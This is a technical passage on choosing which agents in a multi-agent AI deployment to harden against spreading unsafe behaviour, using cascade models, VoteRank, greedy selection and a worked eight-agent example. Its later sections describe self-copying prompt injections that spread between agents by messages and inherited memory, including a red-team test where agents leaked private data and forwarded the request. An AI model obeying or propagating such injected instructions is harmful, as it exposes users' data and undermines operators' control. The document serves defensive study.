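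In the first round, a node's score is its degree. Once a node is elected, its neighbours lose its vote, and nodes two steps away lose part of the votes they get from neighbours they share with it. Each round changes only the scores within two steps of the elected node, so on a sparse network the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes.

Zhang and colleagues first tested VoteRank mainly on the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model of an epidemic. In their version, each infected node tries to infect one neighbour per step and succeeds with a set probability. Infected nodes recover at a set rate and are then immune. The networks were YouTube friendships, co-authorships among physicists and two collections of linked web pages. VoteRank's seeds infected more nodes, and infected them faster, than seeds chosen by the other rankings, including PageRank and k-shell. VoteRank's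 seeds were also further apart. Its advantage was small when there were few seeds, because it then had few earlier choices to take into account.

SIR is a simple contagion, so these results are no evidence that VoteRank works for a complex one. VoteRank also has the least advantage over simpler rankings when an operator can protect only two or three agents.

### VoteRank on the software team

The software team has 11 channels between 8 agents. If we ignore the channels' directions, each channel adds 1 to the degree of both agents it connects, so the mean degree is 22/8 = 2.75 and the reduction in step 4 is 1/2.75, or about 0.36.

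The Planner wins the first round with 5 votes, and no other agent has more than 3. It then stops voting, and the voting ability of its five neighbours (Intake, Retriever, Coder, Tester and Writer) falls to 0.64, while that of the Browser and the Deployer stays at 1. The Deployer wins the second round with 1.91 votes, getting 0.64 from each of the Coder, Tester and Writer. The Retriever gets 1.64, made up of 1 from the Browser and 0.64 from the Writer, and the Coder, Tester and Writer also get 1.64 each.

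The Deployer wins the vote because it has several neighbours and no channel to the Planner. But it sends to nobody, so hardening it could save only the Deployer itself. With random thresholds, starting the cascade from both the Planner and the Deployer, instead of the Planner alone, raises the spread only from 4.33 to 4.5. VoteRank finds good spreaders by spacing out well-connected nodes, but the nodes it picks need not be ones a cascade has to pass through.

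Zhang and colleagues also give a version for directed networks, in which receivers vote for their senders. After each election, only the winner and its receivers lose voting ability. The mean degree is now the mean number of receivers, 11/8 = 1.375, so the reduction is 0.73. The Planner again wins first, with 3 votes from the Coder, Tester and Writer, whose voting ability falls to 0.27. The Coder comes second with 1.27 votes, 1 from the Deployer and 0.27 from the Tester. The Deployer gets no votes.

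This fixes the Deployer's score, but the Coder is no better as a second seed. The Coder always adopts once the Planner has, so seeding it too adds nothing. Seeding the Retriever instead would have added 1.67 agents. After the Planner is elected, the directed rule takes votes away from agents that send to the Planner or share receivers with it. An agent that only receives from the Planner can therefore keep a high score, even though the Planner already reaches it.

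VoteRank was designed for large networks, so an example with eight agents is too small to judge it. The example does show that the ranking ignores both the channel weights and the thresholds.

### A test under linear thresholds

*Rank-Refining Seed Selection Methods for Budget Constrained Influence Maximisation in Multilayer Networks* (Czuba and Bródka, 2024) contains the most thorough comparison under linear thresholds. A multilayer network connects the same people in a separate layer for each kind of relationship. For example, one layer may link employees who work together, and another may link employees who have lunch together.

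Agents that share several kinds of channel form a similar layered network. One layer could contain direct messages, and another could link agents that write to and read from the same memory. A third could link two agents when the first can change what a tool returns to the second, for instance by editing a file.

Czuba and Bródka gave everyone the same threshold. A layer is positive for a person if the share of their neighbours in that layer who have adopted exceeds the threshold. They compared an OR rule, under which a person adopts if at least one layer is positive, with an AND rule, which requires every layer in which the person appears to be positive. An AI agent that obeys an instruction wherever it finds it follows OR, while one that acts only when its messages, memory and tools agree is closer to AND.

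The sixteen methods included degree, neighbourhood size, PageRank, k-shell, VoteRank, several methods based on communities or cliques, greedy selection and random choice, but not betweenness. Czuba and Bródka adapted VoteRank in two ways. One version ranks people separately in each layer and averages their positions. The other, which they propose as new, holds a single vote in which two people count as neighbours if any layer connects them.

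They tested the methods on ten smaller networks and then tested the best five on two large ones. Six of the twelve networks were artificial, with 1,000 people each. The real ones ranged from 61 university employees to 61,702 users of a virtual world for teenagers. Thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The seed sets contained 1% to 30% of the network under OR and 15% to 40% under AND, because seed sets large enough to take over a whole network under OR often failed to start a cascade under AND.

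They measured success by the gain, which leaves out the seeds themselves:

gain = 100 × (final adopters − seeds) / (all people − seeds).

When the Browser is the only seed in the software team and every threshold is 0.5, seven of the eight agents end up adopting. The gain is therefore 100 × (7 − 1)/(8 − 1), or 86%.

Czuba and Bródka ranked the methods by gain for every combination of network, threshold and budget. The table gives the average ranks of some of the methods, where a lower number is better. Ranks on the large networks are out of only five methods.

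| Method | Smaller networks, OR | Smaller networks, AND | Large networks, OR | Large networks, AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoteRank, single vote | 3.14 | 2.89 | 2.13 | 1.21 |
| VoteRank, layer by layer | 2.59 | 4.27 | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| Neighbourhood size with discount | 3.06 | 2.66 | 2.76 | 2.14 |
| Degree with discount | 2.64 | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.27 |
| PageRank, layer by layer | 2.64 | 4.48 | 2.77 | 4.13 |
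| Degree | 2.90 | 5.05 | – | – |
| k-shell, layer by layer | 3.19 | 7.04 | – | – |
| Random choice | 4.84 | 6.96 | – | – |

The two discount methods lower the scores of a chosen seed's neighbours, much as VoteRank does. A version of VoteRank came first among the rankings in three of the four columns, though not always the same version. The layer-by-layer version had the worst overall average of the five on the large networks. No method was best everywhere, and the gain depended more on the network than on the method.

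The choice of method mattered most when spreading was hard. Under OR, the methods achieved similar gains, and even random selection did well on the artificial random networks. Under AND, k-shell and two of the methods based on communities and cliques ranked below random selection on average. On a large co-authorship network, the average gains of single-vote VoteRank and PageRank under AND differed by 51 percentage points.

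Czuba and Bródka could run greedy selection only on the four smaller real networks, where it did better than every ranking. Its average place was 1.03 under OR and 1.43 under AND, compared with 2.56 and 2.43 for the best ranking. These networks had between 61 and 417 members, a plausible size for a deployment. An operator who knows the thresholds therefore has little reason to prefer a ranking to greedy selection when predicting the worst seeds.

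Czuba and Bródka also mapped how the gain depends on the seed budget and the threshold together. Most maps had a region where the cascade reached everyone and another where it hardly spread, with a band of partial cascades between them. For VoteRank on the network of university employees under OR, the highest threshold that still allowed full cascades rose only with the logarithm of the number of seeds. Czuba and Bródka conclude that a campaign gains more by making everyone easier to persuade than by adding seeds. A defender would correspondingly raise every agent's threshold a little, perhaps by changing their shared instructions, before choosing which few to harden. That is plausible, but it is an inference from experiments on seeding.

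The common threshold may suit agents that share a language model better than it suits people. The large seed sets suit agent deployments less well, because a 15% budget in a deployment of a hundred agents means fifteen entry points at once, many more than an attacker gets from one poisoned web page. Channels in the test also ran both ways and had equal weight within each layer.

### Diminishing returns with several layers

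Czuba and Bródka show with a counterexample that spread in their model is not submodular. Their network has eleven people and three layers, with every threshold at 0.5 and the OR rule. Adding person 5 to a seed set containing only person 11 raises the number of people captured from two to three. Adding person 5 to a seed set of persons 6 and 11 raises it from three to all eleven. Person 5 adds more to the larger seed set, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection does not apply.

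They attribute this to the rule for combining layers. Their example is not enough to establish that cause, because a fixed threshold can have the same effect in a single layer, as it did with the Browser and Intake in the software team at 0.6.

Assuming random thresholds separates the two causes. Suppose an agent draws an independent uniform threshold for each of two layers, and its adopting senders have total weight x in the first layer and y in the second. Under OR, the agent adopts with probability 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). This has diminishing returns, so the agent passes Mossel and Roch's test and the guarantee holds. Under AND, the probability is xy. A first adopting sender in the message layer then adds nothing if the memory layer has no adopters, but raises the probability if it has some. So AND can break the guarantee even when thresholds are random, while OR breaks it only in combination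 with something else, such as fixed thresholds.

### Comparisons since 2024

Two later studies also ranked VoteRank first. In *Influence Prediction in Collaboration Networks*, Lin, Schaposnik and Wu (2025) hid 10% or 30% of the links among 5,242 physicists, added predicted links, and then chose 25 seeds. VoteRank's seeds reached the most people, and did so fastest, both in a simple contagion and when everyone had the same threshold. In the threshold case, choosing the 25 most central people was also competitive.

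Hołowacz and Bródka (2026), in *Beyond Individual Influence*, simulated 1,000 people in a two-layer network. At each update, one person consults four randomly drawn neighbours in each layer and adopts an opinion only if all eight answers agree. VoteRank performed best when there was no random noise, especially with seed budgets of 3% and 5%, while k-shell and seeding whole cliques often did no better than choosing seeds at random. The tightly grouped seeds agreed among themselves but converted few people outside their groups.

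However, the rule is less demanding than it looks, because a person may draw the same neighbour four times. If one of a person's two neighbours in each layer has adopted, that person will convert in 1 update out of 256 on average. Without noise nobody drops the seeded opinion, so repeated attempts eventually succeed. The process resembles a slow simple contagion more than a strict threshold, which may explain why scattered seeds did so well.

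Other evidence suggests that spacing seeds apart helps only under some conditions. In *Applicability of the Minimal Dominating Set for Influence Maximisation in Multilayer Networks*, Czuba, Jia and colleagues (2025) restricted several rankings, though not VoteRank, to a small set of people chosen so that everyone else had a neighbour in the set in every layer. Choosing seeds from this set improved the spread mainly under AND, with low thresholds and large budgets. At higher thresholds under AND, the unrestricted rankings usually did better. The likely reason, described in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025), is that seeds placed close together reinforce each other and can quickly convert their shared neighbours. An attacker facing agents with high thresholds might therefore do best to concentrate on one team.

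VoteRank's lead also depends on the type of cascade. An earlier paper, *Seed selection for information cascade in multilayer networks* (Erlandsson, Bródka and Borg, 2017), tested independent cascades and found that plain degree scored highest. Degree's lead over VoteRank was not statistically significant, but degree was much faster to compute.

VoteRank has the practical advantage that its ranking changes little when part of the network is missing. Stolarski, Czuba and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Reduction in Multirelational Networks*, removed up to 90% of the links from multilayer networks and checked how well each ranking still matched the true order of spreaders in simulated independent cascades. At the highest level of removal, VoteRank's match score fell by 0.03 on average, slightly less than the other methods' scores did. This is reassuring for an operator whose configuration files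 omit some of the channels through memory and tools. But all these comparisons judged nodes by how far a cascade spreads from them, so a stable ranking can still be the wrong one for defence. Czuba and Bródka describe containing a cascade as a separate problem for which the rankings are still unproven.

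## Choosing agents to protect instead of agents to seed

The Planner captures more of the software team as a seed than the Retriever does, 4.33 agents against 3.83. But if a poisoned web page compromises the Browser, the Retriever is the better agent to harden. Everything the Browser sends goes through the Retriever, so hardening it prevents all the other adoptions, 3.83 on average. Hardening the Planner prevents only 2.17, because half the time the Planner would not have adopted the behaviour anyway, and the behaviour can still pass directly from the Retriever to the Writer.

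So the best spreader can be the wrong agent to protect. Greedy selection still works for a defender, but it has to maximise a different quantity.

### The defender's objective

Suppose the behaviour enters at agent s after the operator has perfectly hardened a set of agents H. Let σ_s(H) be the resulting spread. The number of agents saved is

A_s(H) = σ_s(∅) − σ_s(H),

where ∅ stands for hardening nobody. A hardened agent counts as saved if it would otherwise have adopted. The operator does not know the entry point, so each possible s gets a probability π(s), and the objective is the average

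A(H) = Σ π(s) A_s(H).

The operator wants the H that makes A(H) as large as possible within the budget.

Researchers usually call this problem influence minimisation and assume the entry point is known. Sun, Rui and Chen (2022), in *Scalable Adversarial Attack Algorithms on Influence Maximization*, describe it as an attack on a competitor's campaign, though their examples also include quarantine and freezing fake accounts. They delete nodes from the network. In the linear threshold model, deleting a node has the same effect on the cascade as hardening it perfectly, because a deleted node neither adopts the behaviour nor passes it on.

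### Why agents saved has diminishing returns

With random thresholds, the live-edge picture from the seeding problem also works for protection. Each agent keeps at most one incoming channel, so following the kept channels backwards from any agent, from receiver to sender, traces a single path. The path ends at the entry point, at an agent that kept no channel, or in a loop. The starting agent adopts only if its path leads back to the entry point, and hardening saves it only if a hardened agent, possibly the starting agent itself, is on that path.

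For example, suppose the Planner and the Writer both keep the Retriever's channel, the Tester keeps the Coder's, and the Deployer keeps the Writer's. If the Browser is the entry point, the Deployer's path runs back through the Writer and the Retriever. Hardening the Retriever, the Writer or the Deployer itself saves the Deployer, but hardening the Planner does not. Hardening the Planner saves the Tester, because the Tester's path runs back through the Coder, the Planner and the Retriever.

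This makes agents saved a coverage function. Each hardened agent covers the paths it lies on, and the operator wants to cover as many paths as possible. Hardening one more agent gains only the paths that run through it and contain no agent from the existing set. The larger that set, the fewer such paths remain. So whenever H is contained in K and v is an agent outside K,

A(H ∪ {v}) − A(H) ≥ A(K ∪ {v}) − A(K).

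The inequality holds in every live-edge picture and for every entry point, so it also holds for the average. Hardening another agent also never reduces the number saved. Together, these two properties guarantee that greedy selection saves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size would save. Sun and colleagues prove this guarantee for a known set of seeds, with the usual small loss ε from estimating the spread by sampling.

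*Blocking Self-avoiding Walks Stops Cyber-epidemics* (Nguyen, Cano and colleagues, 2017) shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless P = NP. The argument also depends on each agent having only one path back. Under independent cascades an agent can have several, and *Efficient Influence Minimization via Source-Integrated Sampling* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which returns increase.

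The 63% guarantee applies to the number of agents saved, so greedy selection can still leave many more compromised agents than the best choice would. If 100 agents would adopt without protection and the best choice saves 90 of them, the bound guarantees only that greedy selection saves about 57 or more. That could leave 43 compromised agents instead of 10. An operator who can tolerate only a few compromised agents should simulate the cascade with the chosen set protected and check how many agents still adopt.

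### Exposure and spread

For a single protected agent, there is a simple link between protection and seeding. In a network without loops, hardening agent h saves

A_s({h}) = (probability that h adopts) × σ({h}),

where σ({h}) is the spread from h as the only seed. Whether the behaviour gets as far as h depends on the agents upstream of h, and how far it would go from there depends on the agents downstream. No agent is in both groups, so the two are independent and we can multiply them.

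When the Browser is the entry point, the Planner has a 1/2 chance of adopting. Its spread is 4.33, so hardening it saves 1/2 × 4.33 ≈ 2.17. The table gives the results for all six candidates.

| Hardened agent | Chance of adopting, entry at Browser | Spread as a seed | Saved, entry at Browser | Saved, entry at Intake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.50 | 4.33 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
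| Retriever | 1.00 | 3.83 | 3.83 | 0 | 1.92 |
| Coder | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Writer | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Tester | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Deployer | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Influence maximisation measures how far a behaviour spreads from an agent but leaves out exposure, the chance that the behaviour reaches that agent in the first place. Marketers can ignore exposure because giving someone a free sample makes that person a seed. But an operator gains little by protecting a strong spreader that the attack seldom reaches.

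In a network with loops, the product is only an upper limit, because it can count routes that pass through the same agent both before and after h, and a live path never visits an agent twice.

The formula also shows that a centrality of the Katz type would suit a defender. Katz centrality counts the walks that lead out of a node along its channels and gives longer walks less weight. In a loop-free network with random thresholds, an agent's spread is exactly a score of this type. To calculate it, we multiply the channel weights along each path that starts at the agent, then add the products, with 1 for the agent itself. We can find the agent's exposure by doing the same for the paths from the entry point to the agent. An operator who trusts the weights can therefore calculate the best single agent to harden without simulation.

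*Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks* (Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira, 2026) uses two adapted versions of Katz centrality to choose which nodes to monitor in networks of control systems, such as those that run water distribution. The attacker injects false data while trying to stay below the monitors' alarm levels. In *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems* (Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira, 2026), monitor placements based on degree, betweenness or closeness (how near a node is to all the others) performed somewhat worse than the best placement on random networks but took much less time to find. These results are encouraging for centrality as a guide to defence, but they are not evidence about threshold cascades, because disturbances in these systems change continuously and add up, with no threshold to cross.

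### Uncertain entry points

If the behaviour is equally likely to enter at the Browser or at Intake, the Planner becomes the best single agent to harden. It saves 2.17 agents in either case, while the Retriever saves 3.83 when the behaviour enters at the Browser and none when it enters at Intake, an average of 1.92. The Retriever is better only if more than about 57% of attacks enter at the Browser. So an estimate of where attacks come from can matter as much as the shape of the network.

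With two agents to harden, greedy selection picks the Planner first and then the Retriever. Hardening both saves 3.00 agents on average, the most any choice could save, because the average spread is 4.00 and the entry point always adopts. This is less than the sum of their separate averages, which is 4.08, because some paths from the Browser run through both agents.

VoteRank does worse. Its standard version picks the Planner and the Deployer, which save 2.25. The version for directed networks picks the Planner and the Coder, which save 2.17, no more than the Planner alone. VoteRank avoids the Retriever because it is next to the Planner, and two neighbouring seeds often capture the same agents. But two hardened agents are redundant only on paths that contain both. Hardening both the Planner and the Retriever is useful because the Planner blocks everything from Intake and the Retriever blocks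 everything from the Browser.

This result does not show how well rankings work in general. Among the six candidates, the Planner and the Retriever have the highest betweenness and the highest PageRank computed with the edges reversed. Greedy seed selection restricted to the candidates would choose the same two. But if only one agent can be protected and the Browser is known to be the entry point, all these methods would choose the Planner, which saves 2.17 agents, when another choice would save 3.83.

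Several agents may also receive the behaviour at once. Nguyen, Cano and colleagues give each suspected node its own probability of being a source and average over all the combinations. An agent's path then ends at the first real source it meets, so the coverage argument still holds. Sun and colleagues measure the joint spread from all the seeds, whereas an earlier objective they discuss adds up the spread from each seed alone. The earlier objective is right for an operator who expects one entry point but does not know which, because it equals the average spread over equally likely entry points multiplied by the number of those points.

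An average can also hide a bad case. Hardening only the Retriever does nothing against an attack through Intake, and an attacker who learned of the choice would use Intake.

### Unequal harm

So far every compromised agent has counted the same, but the Deployer releases the program. Suppose compromising it does as much harm as compromising ten ordinary agents. If the unsafe behaviour enters at the Browser, hardening the Deployer then saves the equivalent of 5.83 agents instead of 0.58, almost as much as hardening the Planner, which saves 5.92.

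The Retriever is still far ahead at 9.08, because hardening it protects the Deployer completely and the other agents as well. In general, if hardening is perfect, hardening a valuable agent directly is never better than hardening an agent that lies on every path to it.

The result changes when no single agent has that position. With both entry points equally likely, hardening the Planner saves 5.92, the Deployer 5.00 and the Retriever 4.54. The Deployer was last in the unweighted table and is now second. It would overtake the Planner if its compromise counted as more than 21 agents. A ranking based on the network alone cannot reflect this, because the harm from compromising the Deployer depends on what it is allowed to do.

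The guarantee still holds when agents have different values. Each path is weighted by the value of the agent at its end, and each greedy step picks the agent that adds the most covered value. The best pair is still the Planner and the Retriever, which again save everything except the entry point, for a total value of 7.50.

Agents may also differ in how costly they are to harden, for example because hardening makes some of them worse at their jobs. Nguyen, Cano and colleagues note that algorithms for coverage problems with costs can handle this. The greedy rule then has to consider gain per unit of cost, and it needs extra safeguards. Otherwise it might choose a low-cost agent with a good ratio and leave too little of the budget for the agent that matters most.

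### Hardening that sometimes fails

Suppose now that hardening works on each agent only with probability q, independently of the others and of the thresholds, and that an agent behaves as before when it fails. A path with j hardened agents on it is then blocked with probability

1 − (1 − q)^j.

The next hardened agent on the same path raises this by q(1 − q)^j, which shrinks as j grows. Returns therefore still diminish on every path, and so on average, which means greedy selection keeps its guarantee. The same argument works if q differs from agent to agent.

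The best set can change, though. With q at 0.8 and both entry points equally likely, these are the results for the three pairs:

| Hardened pair | Perfect hardening | Each works 80% of the time, independently | Both work or both fail, 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and Retriever | 3.00 | 2.57 | 2.40 |
| Planner and Deployer | 2.25 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Planner and Coder | 2.17 | 1.89 | 1.73 |

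If hardening always works, hardening the Coder as well as the Planner adds no protection, because every path through the Coder also runs through the Planner. If hardening can fail, the Coder serves as a backup, which makes it a slightly better choice than the Deployer.

The last column describes hardening with a weakness common to all the hardened agents, such as a safety instruction that the same injected text defeats everywhere. A backup that fails whenever the original does adds no protection, so the Coder falls behind again. The guarantee still holds, because the number of agents saved is still an average of coverage functions, one for each pattern of failures. But an operator who assumes failures are independent will overvalue a second layer of the same defence.

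Hardening might also make an agent less responsive without making it immune. Cutting all its incoming weights by 80% has the same results as hardening that works 80% of the time, because in the live-edge picture, keeping a channel with a fifth of its original probability is equivalent to keeping it with its original probability and then cutting it four times out of five.

### Protecting channels

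The operator can also protect channels. In a 2014 thesis, *Optimizing the Structure of Diffusion Networks*, Khalil proved that under the linear threshold model the spread that remains after deleting nodes or edges is supermodular, the reverse of submodular. This means that deleting a given node or edge after others reduces the spread by no more than deleting it earlier would have. Nguyen, Cano and colleagues credit Khalil and co-authors with the first edge-removal algorithm that guarantees a fraction 1 − 1/e − ε of the best reduction, but say the algorithm needs too many samples to be practical on large networks.

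The reason is again that unsafe behaviour reaches each agent along a single path, so cutting a channel saves every agent whose path uses it. With entry at the Browser, cutting the channel from the Retriever to the Planner saves 2.17 agents, and cutting the one from the Retriever to the Writer saves 0.67. Cutting both saves 2.83, the same number that monitoring would save if it stopped every unsafe message from the Retriever. Hardening the Retriever saves one more agent, the Retriever itself.

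Cutting channels has diminishing returns, which implies that hardening agents does too. *DiffIM* (2025) describes removing a node as removing all its edges together. Perfectly hardening an agent requires removing only its incoming edges. Returns still diminish when channels are cut in these bundles, because a bundle adds less when the operator has already cut more of the paths it would block.

If an operator has separate budgets for agents and channels, greedy selection can take whichever protection saves the most at each step until one budget runs out, then continue with the other. Sun and colleagues show that this procedure has a guarantee of 1/2 − ε instead of 1 − 1/e − ε.

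These results assume that the receiver's other weights don't change. If the operator cuts the channel from Intake to the Planner, the Planner still gives the Retriever a weight of only 1/2, and the other half is unassigned. A real agent might well rely entirely on its remaining source. The Retriever's weight would then rise to 1, so cutting a healthy channel would worsen an attack through the Browser, which would capture seven agents every time instead of 4.83 on average.

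Hardening avoids this problem because a hardened agent keeps sending ordinary messages. This is a good reason to prefer hardening to isolation if agents weigh their senders against each other, which would have to be measured.

### Finding the agents in a large network

For eight agents we can work out every probability by hand. For a large network, Sun and colleagues and Nguyen, Cano and colleagues sample the backward paths directly:

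1. Pick an agent at random.
2. Walk backwards from it, choosing each sender with a probability equal to its channel weight.
3. Keep the path if it reaches an entry point. Discard it if it stops early or runs into a loop.
4. Repeat until there are enough paths.
5. Harden the agent that lies on the most paths, remove those paths, and continue until the budget runs out.

One collection of paths can score any set of agents, so there is no need to run a new simulation for each set.

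When the behaviour reaches only a small part of the network, most walks fail to reach an entry point. If the network has no loops, Sun and colleagues make every walk reach one by choosing each sender in proportion to its weight multiplied by its probability of adopting. For the Writer, with entry at the Browser, these products are 1/2 for the Retriever and 1/4 for the Planner, so the walk goes to the Retriever two times out of three. On four social networks with up to 100,000 people, this version was at least ten times faster than their other methods and usually reduced the spread by about as much. They did not test centrality rankings.

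Nguyen, Cano and colleagues compared their method with centrality rankings, methods for finding the best seeds, and the earlier edge-removal algorithm, on networks with up to 1.5 billion edges. Their choices were consistently 10% to 20% more effective than those of the next-best method. This is direct evidence that looking for the best spreaders is not the best way to contain a threshold cascade, though the loss in effectiveness need not be severe. The evidence comes from social networks whose thresholds were assumed to be random, so it supports the method only where that assumption holds.

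### When thresholds are fixed

Suppose an agent has three senders, all of which will adopt the unsafe behaviour, and it adopts once two of them have. Hardening one sender doesn't protect the agent, because the other two are enough to make it adopt. Hardening a second sender as well prevents it from adopting. The second hardening has more effect than the first, so returns no longer diminish.

The Deployer is in this position when every threshold is 0.5. An attack through the Browser then captures every agent except Intake. Hardening only the Coder saves just the Coder, because the Tester and the Writer still convert the Deployer, and hardening only the Writer likewise saves just the Writer. Hardening both saves three agents (the Coder, the Writer and the Deployer), because the Tester alone cannot convert the Deployer.

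This can make greedy selection perform badly. Suppose the Retriever and the Planner cannot be hardened, and add a thousand agents that listen to the same three senders as the Deployer. Hardening the Coder and the Writer together now saves 1,003 agents. But hardening the Coder, the Tester, the Writer or the Deployer alone saves only one agent, so the four are tied for greedy selection's first pick. If it picks the Deployer first, it saves only two agents in all. With random thresholds, hardening the Coder alone would save a quarter of the extra agents on average, so greedy selection would favour the senders from its first pick.

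*The Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (2012) points out that the guarantee for seeding depends on drawing the thresholds after the planner has chosen the seeds. The guarantee for protection likewise depends on drawing them after the planner has chosen which agents to protect.

Other algorithms cannot fully solve the problem either. Suppose a network contains many large groups of agents, where each member listens to the compromised Browser and two relay agents, and adopts the unsafe behaviour once two of these three have. The relays listen only to the Browser, so they all adopt unless the operator hardens them. To save a group, the operator must harden both of its relays. If we draw each relay as a point and join two points whenever they serve the same group, an operator who can harden k agents must find the k points with the most lines between them. This is NP-hard, because solving it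 would also settle whether some k points are all joined to each other, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

Kuhlman and colleagues studied this kind of protection in 2015 as a way to inhibit complex contagions. They proved that when thresholds can be above 1, several versions of the problem have no efficient algorithm that guarantees a result within any fixed factor of the best, unless P = NP. So they developed heuristics, which have no such guarantee but may work well in practice. A review, *Complex Contagions* (2017), describes two of them, which use seeding methods to find the critical nodes.

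If the operator knows the thresholds and the entry point, they can run the cascade step by step and count the new adopters at each step. If the budget covers all the new adopters at some step, hardening them stops the cascade there, because no other agent has enough adopting senders at that point to reach its threshold. In the software team with thresholds of 0.5, the Retriever adopts first, then the Planner and the Writer, then the Coder and the Tester, and finally the Deployer. A budget of one is therefore enough, because hardening the Retriever stops the cascade at the first step.

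An operator who cannot remove the behaviour completely may want to know the smallest group of agents that could sustain it among themselves. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Finding Nontrivial Minimum Fixed Points in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, for agents that drop the behaviour when too few of their contacts have it. They prove that even approximating the size of the smallest such group within a factor of n^(1−ε), where n is the number of agents, is NP-hard. But they also give an exact integer programming method for networks of moderate size.

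Most deployments are small by the standards of this literature, so an operator with a small budget can often test every set of agents under the measured thresholds. The hardness results matter more for deployments of hundreds of agents, where an operator could at least test pairs of agents instead of adding them one at a time.

### Raising thresholds by a little

When thresholds are known, a small increase in one agent's threshold can sometimes replace perfect hardening. If every threshold in the team is 0.5, raising the Planner's to 0.51 stops the Retriever from converting it alone. An attack through the Browser then captures three agents instead of seven. The Retriever would be a better choice for perfect hardening, but raising its threshold slightly has no effect because all its incoming weight comes from the Browser, so it adopts at any threshold up to 1.

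*Intervention Problems in the Linear Threshold Model* (Como, Durand and Fagnani, 2026) analyses the reverse problem, in which a planner wants every agent to adopt. The planner can lower any agent's threshold, at a cost that depends on the size of the reduction, and looks for the set of reductions that produces a full cascade at the lowest total cost. An attacker who can weaken agents slightly, perhaps by adding persuasive text to a shared memory, would want to solve the same problem.

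The problem can be treated as choosing the order in which agents adopt, one at a time. Each agent is already influenced by those that adopted before it, so an intervention has to make up only the shortfall between that influence and the agent's threshold. The best order has the smallest total shortfall. If the Browser has already adopted and every threshold is 0.6, the Retriever follows without intervention. The combined influence on the Planner is then 0.5, which is 0.1 below its threshold. Lowering that threshold by 0.1 makes the Planner adopt, and the Coder, Tester, Writer and Deployer follow without further help, so the cascade reaches seven agents instead of two.

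Finding the best order is NP-complete in general. When all thresholds are 1/2, the minimum cost depends on the smallest number of separate paths that can cover the network, with each path given a direction so that no loops form. Como and colleagues call this number the oriented path number.

For an operator, the least cost measures how close a deployment is to a full cascade. If it is low, many agents may be only slightly below their thresholds, and a weakness that looks minor in one agent could have large effects. The least-cost order for an attacker suggests checking agents with the smallest shortfalls first, such as the Planner here. But it does not directly identify the best agents to harden, because raising thresholds to contain an attack is a different problem from lowering them to complete one.

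### Spreading a warning

An operator might also start a rival cascade, for example with a warning that agents pass to each other. *Influence Blocking Maximization in Social Networks under the Competitive Linear Threshold Model* (He, Song and colleagues, 2011) studies how to choose the agents that receive such a message first. In its model, each channel has one weight for the harmful message and another for the warning, and each agent draws a separate random threshold for each message. An agent keeps whichever message converts it first. If both would convert it at the same step, it adopts the harmful one.

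Suppose the Browser is the entry point, the warning starts at the Planner at the same time, and both messages have the same weights. The Planner is safe, and so are the Coder and the Tester, which receive messages only from agents that have the warning. The Writer adopts the warning at the first step with probability 1/2. If it doesn't, the Retriever converts it to the unsafe behaviour at the second step with probability 1/2, so its chance of becoming unsafe falls from 3/4 to 1/4. The Deployer's chance falls to 1/24. The warning saves 2.54 agents on average, compared with 2.17 for hardening the Planner, because it can also protect agents further along from messages that bypass the Planner.

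He et al. prove that choosing where to start the warning is NP-hard, but that the reduction in harmful adoptions is submodular. Greedy selection therefore has the 63% guarantee here too. They contrast this with other researchers' result on nearly the same model, which shows that the objective is not submodular when the aim is to spread one's own message as widely as possible against a competing one, so the guarantee does not carry over.

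Greedy selection took more than eight hours on a network of 6,400 nodes. A faster method that He and colleagues designed for the linear threshold model blocked the harmful message about as well as greedy selection, and often much better than simple rankings such as degree. Speed matters more for warnings than for hardening because an operator usually sends a warning only after an attack has begun, and more agents adopt the harmful message with every step of delay.

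The model also assumes that an agent with the warning never adopts the unsafe behaviour. Language models may sometimes adopt it anyway, especially if the warning is general and the injected instruction is specific. Teaching agents to accept warnings from each other and pass them on also creates a risk, because an attacker could present an injected instruction as a warning. An operator who uses this defence would need some way for agents to check that a warning came from the operator.

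## Injected instructions that spread by a single message

A threshold reasonably describes how an agent takes up a norm, but an injected instruction may not need several senders. If one message can make an agent obey the instruction and pass it on, the independent cascade model is the better description, and greedy selection of agents to harden no longer has its 63% guarantee.

### How an agent passes an instruction on

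To spread, a self-copying instruction must get each agent to obey text that arrived as ordinary content and then reproduce enough of it for the next agent to obey it too. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, gave an early demonstration with chains of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page that contained the instruction, and the later ones planned, summarised and edited. When an attack failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the instruction, while GPT-3.5 more often did nothing or made a mistake. Both kinds of failure lower p(u,v), the probability that agent u converts agent v.

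An attack spreads deep into a deployment by copying itself. Lee and Tiwari also tried an instruction that only told the first agent what to say to the second. When agents saw only part of the message history, this version rarely got past two agents. The self-copying version went further, though it succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw the full history. With a shared history, an agent can receive the instruction even if the previous agent ignored it, whereas in a strict chain the attack ends as soon as one agent fails to pass the instruction on.

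Agents can also pass instructions on through memory. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) studied agents that create subagents to do part of their work. A new subagent may start with a copy of its parent's memory, including any malicious instruction in it. They demonstrated this on OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, with models from several companies. In their model each subagent has exactly one parent, so there is no second sender to reinforce the instruction and no reason to count senders against a threshold.

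### Evidence that one exposure can be enough

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, post in forums and message each other. In one test, the researchers sent a single message to one agent, telling it to hand over private data and forward the same request to another agent of its choice. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and all complied. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

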